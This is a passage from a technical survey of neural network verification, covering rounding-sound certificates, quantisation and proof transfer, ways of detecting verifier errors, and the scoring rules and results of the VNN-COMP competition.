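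*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, a tool that represents rounded calculations by real-number intervals wide enough to contain the results, then applies an exact mixed-integer programming solver to the resulting network. Its certificates allow for the rounding that these intervals model, but the method limits the size of the networks it can verify. Murray notes that the published tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks an order of magnitude smaller than Murray's own.

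Another approach treats the network as a computer program. Software verifiers can model each floating-point operation in C code, so in principle they can prove properties of the actual implementation. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 tasks, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks and an incorrect one on 3%, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh improved the results little. These tools cannot yet replace neural network verifiers.

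### Lipschitz certificates with a proven rounding margin

Murray's method adds a margin for rounding error and proves that it is large enough. Write m for the exact margin and m̂ for the one the machine computes. Let E_x be a bound on the difference between them at the image x, and E_ball a bound that holds everywhere within distance ε. For any permitted input x′,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

≥ m(x) − L·ε − E_ball

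≥ m̂(x) − E_x − L·ε − E_ball.

If the last line is positive for every rival class, the machine assigns the same class to every permitted input it can represent. The argument has to use the exact margin because the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Its output can jump by a fixed amount even when two inputs are extremely close.

The bounds on rounding error start from u, the largest relative error of one rounded operation, which is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. Apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact one by at most

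((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

This formula holds for every order of addition. If the three numbers in the opening example are products, the formula gives a limit of about 6, while the actual error is at most 1. The program carries such limits through the network. At each layer, it multiplies the error from earlier layers by the most the layer can amplify it, then adds the layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

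The guarantee covers any order of addition, but only at a stated precision and under a stated rounding rule. The current program handles fully connected ReLU networks. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the program. The main theory also assumes that numbers very close to zero are handled in the standard way, whereas TensorFlow replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray extends the proof by hand to cover this, but the extended proof still doesn't cover fused operations or special hardware routines.

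Murray measured certified accuracy on full test sets and compared the results with those of DeepPoly in the verification package ERAN, which includes rounding terms in its bounds. EMNIST extends MNIST to letters, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced one. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent; "with measurements" is explained below.

| Images | Lipschitz, real | Lipschitz, 32-bit | Lipschitz, 32-bit with measurements | DeepPoly, real | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
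|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

Allowing for rounding reduces the Lipschitz method's certified accuracy by at most three percentage points on four of the datasets, but by more than half on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input vector, while the margin that certification normally requires grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images have many more values and are certified at a smaller radius, so rounding matters much more there. The architecture does not explain the larger loss, since the EMNIST ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

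The measurements recover part of the loss. Before deployment, the program also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the 32-bit values deviate from the 64-bit ones at the image, instead of assuming the worst case. It uses the same run to tighten the limits on the hidden values throughout the ball.

Murray's 32-bit figures for DeepPoly leave out some of the rounding error and cover only a box inside the Euclidean ball, both of which favour DeepPoly. But all five networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which probably favours Murray's method. The drop from each method's real-number figure to its 32-bit figure is more informative, and on four datasets this drop is far larger for DeepPoly. DeepPoly's analysis adds a rounding term to each product, and these terms build up through the layers.

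The Lipschitz method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after up to about 90 seconds of preparation for each image network, while DeepPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card. Neither method lost any certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. For a CIFAR-10 input of 3,072 values, n·u in 16-bit arithmetic is 3,072/2,048 = 1.5, so the rounding bound for the first layer exceeds the sum of the products' absolute values. Murray's certifier also issued no certificates at the standard radii for the networks with added biases.

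### Certificates after quantisation or pruning

Developers often make a trained network smaller before they deploy it. Quantisation stores its weights, and sometimes its other numbers, with fewer digits, while pruning sets some weights to zero. Both change the network's function, usually by much more than floating-point rounding does. A certificate for the original network therefore guarantees nothing about the compressed one unless there is a bound on that change.

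Take the margin

m = 0.5·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.5, with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1.

The network's minimum output is 0.04, so a verifier can certify that the output is always positive. Pruning the smaller weight, 0.1, leaves 0.5·x1 − 0.5, which is −0.05 at x1 = 0.9. Quantising the weights to multiples of 0.25 has the same effect, because 0.1 rounds to 0. The certificate is correct for the original network but does not hold for the pruned or quantised version.

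The change in this example is at most 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, so any certificate with a proven margin above 0.11 would still hold. More generally, a certificate carries over if its proven margin is larger than a proven bound on how far the two networks' margins can differ anywhere in the box. Checking this requires the verifier to report the margin it proved, not only "verified". Differential verification computes bounds on such differences, but Murray notes that existing methods assume real arithmetic for both networks.

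A developer can also verify the quantised network directly. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes the exact integer calculations of such a network as a mixed-integer program. On most of the paper's benchmarks, this encoding solved significantly more problems than SMT methods, and it took about a tenth of the time on problems both could solve.

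Integer addition also gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the available range. Jia and Rinard describe how quantisation can achieve the same on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s0 and every weight a multiple of s1, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s0·s1. If the rounding error is less than half of s0·s1, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. This works only if the hidden activations are quantised too. Many systems store the weights as integers but convert them back to floating point before calculating, so the order of addition still matters.

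### Proof transfer

Proof transfer reuses intermediate results from one verification to speed up another. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced the idea for several properties of the same network. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, extended it to quantised and pruned copies with a tool called FANC. It works in three steps:

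1. For an image, FANC forms boxes around the values at one hidden layer of the original network. It enlarges each box as long as the verifier can still prove that everything inside leads to the correct class. These boxes are templates.
2. For an altered network, FANC adjusts the templates where the hidden values have shifted most. It then checks each template again, using the altered network's remaining layers.
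3. For each set of permitted inputs, the verifier computes bounds only up to the template's layer. If the bounds fit inside a valid template, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier continues to the output as usual.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with two hidden values, 5x1 + 5x2 and 5x1 − 5x2. For x1 between 0 and 0.1 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.4, these range over [1.5, 2.5] and [−2, −1]. Both ranges fit inside a template that allows [0.5, 3.5] and [−2, 1]. Changing the first 5 to a 4 makes the first range [1.5, 2.4], which still fits. The verifier can stop there if the template remains valid for the altered later layers.

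The original certificate does not transfer. Steps 2 and 3 supply new proofs for the later and earlier layers respectively, so the result is as sound as the verifier that computes the bounds. Between 28% and 85% of the templates remained valid after quantisation, depending on the network and number format.

Ugare and colleagues used DeepZ on four robustly trained networks, with 16-bit floating-point and 16-bit and 8-bit integer weights. They compared FANC's running time with that of DeepZ alone:

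| Task | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One quantised network, templates already made | up to 4.1 times, median 1.55 |
| One pruned network, templates already made | up to 2.8 times, median 1.48 |
| The original and one quantised network, including making the templates | 0.99 to 2.35 times |
| Ten versions with 0% to 90% of weights pruned, including making the templates | 1.36 to 1.73 times |

The speed-up can almost disappear when the networks differ too much. On a fully connected MNIST network, it was 2.78 times with 60% of the weights pruned but only 1.09 times with 70% pruned.

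FANC did not speed up verification overall for the robustness property used in most certified-accuracy figures, where every pixel may change by up to ε. That property requires checking only one box per image, so reusing templates saves too little time to offset the time spent making them. FANC is faster for properties that split into many cases. For example, if an attacker may change any 2 × 2 patch of an MNIST image, the verifier must check 729 patch positions, and one template may cover many of them.

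Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that simple template reuse can make verification slower, even over many queries on a single network. Their tool, FastCert, automatically chooses the layers for templates and uses no templates if they are unlikely to help. On average, it ran 1.3 times as fast as an existing template method. On one MNIST network with interval bounds, the existing method was only 1.02 times as fast as verification without templates, while FastCert was 1.40 times as fast.

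## How can a verifier's wrong answers be found?

Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but a verdict of "certified" alone provides no input to test. Comparing several verifiers' results catches some false certificates but misses errors that the verifiers share. Researchers also test verifiers on networks with known counterexamples, have them produce proofs that a separate program can check, and prove that the code of some verifiers is correct.

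### Checking a counterexample

Even a counterexample needs a careful check, because computers round their results. In earlier editions of the VNN-COMP competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specified limits by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that this changes the problem. For example, the margin 1.00001 − x is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so a verifier can correctly certify it. But if the rules allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, another tool can submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is negative, and both answers count as correct.

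In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. They ran the network on each one with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. A counterexample whose output met the required conditions only within a tolerance of 10^−4 could not overturn another tool's certificate.

### Why agreement between tools is weak evidence

Comparing tools reveals a false certificate only if one of them finds a counterexample, which may not happen on hard problems. In the 2023 competition, Marabou certified every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

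Two verifiers that agree may also share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for example, both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. This library used to mishandle average pooling, a layer that slides a small window over the values and outputs the mean at each position. It treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning for networks where the window moves by a different amount. As a result, both verifiers certified the same false properties.

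Errors can also enter before verification starts. Developers usually write a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two versions can differ. For example, an exporter that records a single run can miss operations that the run did not use, and two programs may pad the edges of an image differently. If several verifiers read the same faulty file, they can all correctly certify a network that differs from the one in use.

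The files that specify the property have also caused problems, because the competition's first format had no standard parser and the tools' own parsers differed in subtle ways. The new version of the format, released in 2026, comes with ready-made parsers. These should prevent accidental disagreements, but an error in one of them would affect every tool that uses it.

### Planted counterexamples

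SoundnessBench is a collection of small networks with counterexamples that its developers planted during training. Any certificate that rules out a planted counterexample is false, so a second verifier isn't needed to find the error. The counterexamples must be hard to find, because many verifiers start with a quick attack and, if it succeeds, never run the code that computes bounds.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks of nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers. The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels from two classes, and the radius is 0.2 or 0.5. Each network has 20 inputs, and ten of them have a counterexample planted in the box of allowed changes around them. Each value in the counterexample differs from the original by 98% to 100% of the radius, which puts it close to a corner of the box.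 The box around a list of 25 numbers has more than 33 million corners. The other ten boxes have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every certificate is wrong.

The training loss has two parts. The first makes the network misclassify the planted point x_c. With f_y for the score of the correct class and f_w for the score of the wrong one, it amounts to

max(0, f_y(x_c) − f_w(x_c) + 0.01).

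The printed formula seems to use the correct class's score at the original input, but whether a point is a counterexample depends on both classes' scores at that point. The loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training does not push for a larger lead, which would make the counterexample easier to find. In tests on four settings, networks trained with this limit kept an average of 5.8 to 10 of their ten planted counterexamples hidden, compared with at most 1.2 for networks trained without it.

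The second part is adversarial training on all 20 boxes. Correcting the network at one attacked input can bring back a mistake at an earlier one, so the loss covers the 300 most recent attack results for each box. When Zhou and colleagues used only the latest result, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two of the networks, the researchers estimated the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified input. The average distances were 0.00026 and 0.00073, tiny fractions of the networks' respective radii of 0.5 and 0.2, so an attack can easily miss the misclassified region.

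They gave each verifier 100 seconds per case. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of false certificates:

| Verifier | False certificates | Planted cases it supports |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
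| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

All the false certificates from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involve average pooling and come from the auto_LiRPA error, which the library's developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 19 of the 20 vision-transformer cases and all 10 cases for a network with tanh activations. Marabou's developers suspect the problem lies in its connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

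The zeros in the table are limited evidence of soundness, because a verifier that certifies nothing cannot issue a false certificate. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified none of the ordinary boxes for the average-pooling and tanh networks either. The result is more informative for the simplest convolutional design, where the 2024 version of Marabou certified 45% of the ordinary boxes but none of those with planted counterexamples.

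The benchmark can also miss substantial errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking the radius and the bounds on intermediate layers. On the four networks tested, the first false certificate appeared only when they shrank both by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. When they instead made the tools skip a random share of the branch-and-bound cases, the first false certificate appeared only at a share of 38% to 45%. They present these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but a verifier with bounds 20% too narrow would have passed all four tests. Shrinking the radius by 3% is enough to exclude the planted point, but the error shows up only if the verifier then finishes a proof for the rest of the box, which is hard to do on these networks.

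Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of SoundnessBench for VNN-COMP 2025 in which every instance has a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this version, disclosed this, so unlike the original, it was not a blind test. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses instances known to be robust, so any claimed counterexample must be wrong.

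Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate results. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values fall within the bounds it has computed. A single value outside its bounds reveals an error, even if no false certificate has appeared yet.

### Proofs that another program can check

A benchmark tests a verifier on chosen examples, but a user wants to know whether a particular certificate is correct. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) therefore extended the verifier Marabou to record a proof whenever it finds that no counterexample exists. The proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a neuron into on and off cases, and each branch ends in a short proof that its case is impossible.

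These short proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. A case consists of linear equations and lower and upper limits on the variables. If no values satisfy all of them, the lemma guarantees that multiplying the equations by suitable numbers and adding them gives a single equation that no values within the limits satisfy. Marabou stores only the multipliers, which its solver can compute as it runs.

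Isac and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(−2·ReLU(x1 − x2)), with x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1. The question is whether its output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Let b be the input of the first neuron, so that x1 − x2 − b = 0. If the neuron is off, b is at most 0. Multiplying the equation by −1 gives the first line below, and the limits give the second:

−x1 + x2 + b = 0

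−x1 + x2 + b ≤ −2 + 1 + 0 = −1

The two lines cannot both be true, so this case is impossible. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is below 0.25. If both are on, the second neuron's input is −2x1 + 2x2, which is at most −2, but it must be at least 0 for the neuron to be on, so this last case is impossible too.

The checker must confirm that each split covers both states of a neuron and that each set of multipliers produces a contradiction. This takes multiplication, addition and comparison, but no search or division. Marabou also derives limits from the ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. Marabou adds these steps to the proof as separate lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it uses a rule from a fixed list.

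Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 queries about aircraft collision avoidance for which Marabou found no counterexample. Writing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original verification. The check failed for 77 of more than 1.46 million closed cases, affecting 16 of the 113 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 proved each of the 77 cases impossible in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were correct. A failed check therefore shows that a proof is faulty, but the property may still hold.

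The overhead relative to Marabou at full strength may exceed 5.7%, because Isac and colleagues switched off most features for which Marabou could not yet write proofs. According to Wu and colleagues, proof production in Marabou 2.0 still supports only some of its features. Proofs can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of splits.

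### Verified checkers and shared formats

A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so it can make rounding errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system in which developers can run a program and prove theorems about it. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues proved that its use of Farkas' lemma is sound, that splitting a ReLU misses no solution, and that Marabou's eight rules for ReLU limits are valid. They left a proof of the whole program to future work.

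On 90 robot-navigation queries, both checkers accepted every proof. Marabou's checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the new one about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier, and expect other structures to be faster.

Until recently, the few verifiers that wrote proofs each used their own format, so one tool's checker couldn't check another tool's proofs. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes proofs in Alethe, an existing format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an independent program, can check these proofs in exact arithmetic. Carcara is not formally verified, but other software can translate Alethe proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. PICID also removes lemmas that the final proof doesn't need, using a method adapted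 from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. The tool gave a wrong verdict on one query, and its proof pointed to steps that could have caused the error. Marabou tests each set of multipliers before recording it. If the test fails, PICID marks the step as a "hole", which another solver can examine. Neither PICID's proofs nor those of the 2022 version of Marabou cover preprocessing, in which the tool simplifies the network and the property before the search.

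Alethe is not yet a common format for network verifiers. NeuralSAT still writes proofs in its own format, and its checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues could produce NeuralSAT proofs for only one benchmark, so their comparison of the two tools is limited.

### Certifiers with verified code

Researchers can prove once that the certifier's code is correct, instead of checking a proof for every image. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025) did this for Lipschitz-based certification, which relies on a bound on how fast the margins can change. They used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification.

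Tobler and colleagues also found serious errors in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. One error made L far too small for networks with small weights. To show this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This leaves the network's true sensitivity essentially unchanged, yet the certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the certifier had certified all 8,682. A second error made it certify, at any radius, any input whose class scores were all equal.

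The earlier design was unsound even without these errors. To compute L, a program needs the operator norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Leino and colleagues used the power method, which approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can make L too small. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. It then takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, followed by one more square root for each replacement.

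For a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true norm is 2. Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 after zero, one and two steps. The power method, started from the vector (1, 1), gives 1.58 and then 1.96. Only the Gram iteration values are safe to use in a certificate, because the power method's values are below the true norm.

The verified program is almost as precise as the earlier, unverified one. On an MNIST network at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test outputs, compared with 95.76%. Certifying an output took about 8 milliseconds, but computing tight bounds beforehand took about 20 minutes for the Fashion-MNIST network and hours for the CIFAR-10 one. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its Dafny proof relies on some standard mathematical facts without proving them. The program also assumes that the network itself runs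 in exact arithmetic, so rounding can still make its certificates false.

Proving an entire branch-and-bound verifier correct would be much harder, so other projects address parts of the problem. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, which automatically proves that a certifier's bounding rules are sound or finds errors in them. The developer first has to write the rules in a special language, so the proof does not cover a separate implementation in C++ or Python. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides the input region.

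### What each method can detect

The methods catch different errors:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing verifiers | A false certificate, if another tool finds a counterexample | Shared errors, and hard cases that no tool can falsify |
| Planted counterexamples | A false certificate on the benchmark, whatever its cause | Errors in unsupported or untested layers, and errors too small to produce a false certificate |
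| Checking proofs | A faulty step in the proof of one certificate | Errors in preprocessing or in the exported network |
| Verifying the certifier's code | Errors in the verified parts of the program | False assumptions about the network or how it runs |

The average-pooling error shows why the checker should work out its equations independently from the original network. It would then detect that they differ from those in the proof, whereas a checker that took its equations from the faulty library would accept the false proof.

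### Are interval certificates easier to trust?

An interval certificate is easier to check than a branch-and-bound certificate because a second program can quickly recompute it without a record from the first. The second program needs only the weights, the image, the radius and a few lines of arithmetic for each type of layer. Rounding the bounds outward keeps rounding errors from making the certificate invalid.

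A branch-and-bound certificate depends on many separate bounds and on a set of cases that covers the whole box. Proofs in the aircraft experiment averaged about 13,000 closed cases. A checker can recompute each case without repeating the search. With β-CROWN, for example, it would need only a record of the splits, the slopes and the values of β, given valid limits for the hidden neurons. George and colleagues provide a checker for certificates from CROWN-type tools in the proof assistant Lean. It checks certificates against the same network definition that their system runs, though the proofs don't cover routines on the graphics card.

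A short program can still contain errors. The second error in the certifier by Leino and colleagues was in the final comparison of class scores, one of its simplest steps. Recomputing an interval certificate with the same library would repeat any error in that library. The recomputation is strong evidence only if someone else wrote the second program and that program reads the network that will actually run.

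## How should verification tools be benchmarked?

A benchmark of verification tools should cover networks trained in several ways, penalise wrong verdicts heavily, and count proofs separately from counterexamples. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for such tools, uses varied networks and heavy penalties but combines proofs and counterexamples in one score. Its ranking also depends on which networks it includes and how long each tool may run, so although the winner is a sensible first choice for a new network, another tool may certify more images on it.

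### The rules of VNN-COMP

Developers have entered tools in VNN-COMP every year since 2020, and the organisers run all the tools themselves. Each network is stored in ONNX, a common exchange format, and each property in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes what a counterexample would look like. For robustness, the VNN-LIB file gives the limits on every pixel and the condition that the network scores some other class above the correct one. The tool must find an input that fits the description or prove that none exists.

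Each team chooses one of three rented cloud machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, while the other two have 8 or 32 virtual processors and a graphics card. Ladner and colleagues report that ten of the 13 tools ran on the 32-processor machine in 2026. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time and adjust its time limits accordingly. In 2025, start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds.

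A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 100 images for one classifier. Its proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits should add up to no more than six hours. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds, although some originally took days to verify.

Developers see the benchmarks before they submit their tools. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, set the deadline for new benchmarks at 8 May and for final tool scripts at 30 June. To limit tuning, the organisers ask proposers for a program that generates instances from a random seed (VNN-COMP, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*). Teams fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, so they can tune a tool to the networks but not to the exact images. Random seeds do not prevent such tuning where the instances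 never change, as in the aircraft benchmark, which uses the same ten properties and 45 networks every time.

The teams also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote.

### What a verdict is worth

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict costs 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. If every error came to light, a tool that was right with probability p would gain from guessing only if

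10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 93.75%.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results. A tool with negative points gets 0, so further errors on that benchmark don't lower its score. Rescaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. In 2025, one benchmark on safety certificates for control systems had 12 instances and one on text classification had 1,080. A single correct verdict added 8.3 points to a tool's final score on the control benchmark and 0.09 on the text benchmark.

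Nobody knows the right answer to most benchmark instances in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the network violates the property on that input, every tool that certified the instance was wrong. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, a certificate counts as correct.

A tool can earn points for certificates it has not proved. SobolBox, a one-person entry, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if its search finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it still got full marks on two regular benchmarks, where its verdicts agreed with those of tools that had proofs.

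### The 2025 edition

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and the overall score covered the regular ones. During the evaluation, the organisers found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. The official rankings use an exact check, which required a counterexample to violate the property on the organisers' machine. The alternative check allowed a tolerance of 10^−6.

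| Tool | Score, exact check | Score, with tolerance | Wrong verdicts, exact check | Wrong verdicts, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

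The counts of wrong verdicts also include missing counterexamples.

The exact check let many false certificates through, even though it sounds stricter. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark (small photographs in 100 classes), NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. With only 200 instances, at least 19 counted as both robust and not robust. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's verdicts counted as wrong, and its score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0, moving it from first place to last. For large networks, NNV has a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

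The version of SoundnessBench used that year provides clearer evidence, because every instance had a planted counterexample. Under the exact check, NeuralSAT still received credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18. These false certificates added 24 and 36 points to their official scores. On the text benchmark, SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs, even though α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on 647 of the 1,080 instances. At least 362 instances were therefore credited both as proved and as having a counterexample.

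Wrong verdicts carried a heavy penalty when they were detected. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT solved 112 of the CIFAR-100 instances and PyRAT solved 86, but NeuralSAT also gave four wrong verdicts and so scored 520 points to PyRAT's 860.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the rules for accepting counterexamples need more discussion, and that the organisers should consider using known answers wherever a benchmark has them. They also suggest keeping some benchmarks unchanged to track progress from year to year, reducing tuning, and testing soundness more rigorously. In the long term, they want tools to supply a proof with every certificate. They observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds, run on a graphics card.

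### The 2026 edition and VNN-LIB 2.0

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the competition grew to 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

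SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, came ninth. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. Its developer entered it partly to expose benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between modern tools. Its rank above nnenum and SobolBox does not show that it is a better verifier, because it ran on every benchmark while nnenum ran on 12 and SobolBox on 11, and a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it skips.

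Under the stricter 2026 check, a counterexample whose output violates the property only within the tolerance earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's certificate. Two contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn points. The organisers also published their evaluation software, so developers can test a tool on their own server using the competition's procedure.

The other main change was VNN-LIB 2.0, announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025 and first used in the 2026 competition. It fixes the ambiguous syntax of the first version and can express more properties. For example, the old format could not relate a network's outputs to its inputs. In one benchmark, the workaround was to add connections that copied the inputs to the output, which changed the network that the tools had to verify. Version 2.0 allows such relations, as well as non-linear formulas and properties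 of several networks at once. A developer could use it to ask whether a quantised network's scores stay close to those of the original.

All the regular benchmarks came in both formats, but four of the extended ones came only in the new format, version 2.0. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

### How the choice of networks decides the winner

Training strongly affects how hard a network is to verify, so a benchmark's proposer influences the ranking by choosing the networks. The competition's image-classification networks were trained in very different ways:

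| Benchmark | Proposer | Training | Instances removed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | α,β-CROWN team | With CROWN bounds | Those that plain CROWN certifies |
| Vision transformers | α,β-CROWN team | PGD attacks; for one of two networks, also an interval loss with weight 0.01 | Those that PGD breaks or a CROWN-like method certifies |
| CORA | CORA team | Ordinary, interval-based and set-based training | None mentioned |
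| Traffic signs | Eraşcu and Postovan | No robust training mentioned; most weights are +1 or −1 | None mentioned |
| Challenging Certified Training (2026) | Kaulen | Recent certified training methods | Selected for difficulty |

Most instances from interval-trained networks are easy to verify, because interval propagation alone usually certifies almost as many images as an exact solver. A benchmark of such images would barely distinguish between tools, except by setting apart those that rely on a linear relaxation and never run interval propagation.

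Networks without certified training cause the opposite problem at the usual radii, because most attempts to certify them time out. They can be quite manageable at smaller radii, so their difficulty depends on both the radius and the training.

A verification tool has an advantage on networks trained for the relaxation it uses. In the cross-tests, DeepZ did far better than interval propagation on a DeepZ-trained network but worse on an interval-trained one, so the choice of training method alone would determine which of the two won a competition.

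The CIFAR-100 benchmark could have a similar bias, since its networks were trained with CROWN. α,β-CROWN certified 100 instances, and NeuralSAT, which uses the same bounding library, certified 87. PyRAT and CORA, which are based on zonotopes, certified 61 and 0. The networks are also large, so these differences may be due more to the tools' speed than to how the networks were trained.

Removing the instances that plain CROWN certifies partly offsets the bias, because CROWN-based tools lose their easiest points. On an interval-trained network, however, this filter could label many images as hard even though interval propagation certifies them in one pass, because at large radii CROWN fails to certify most of the images that interval propagation certifies.

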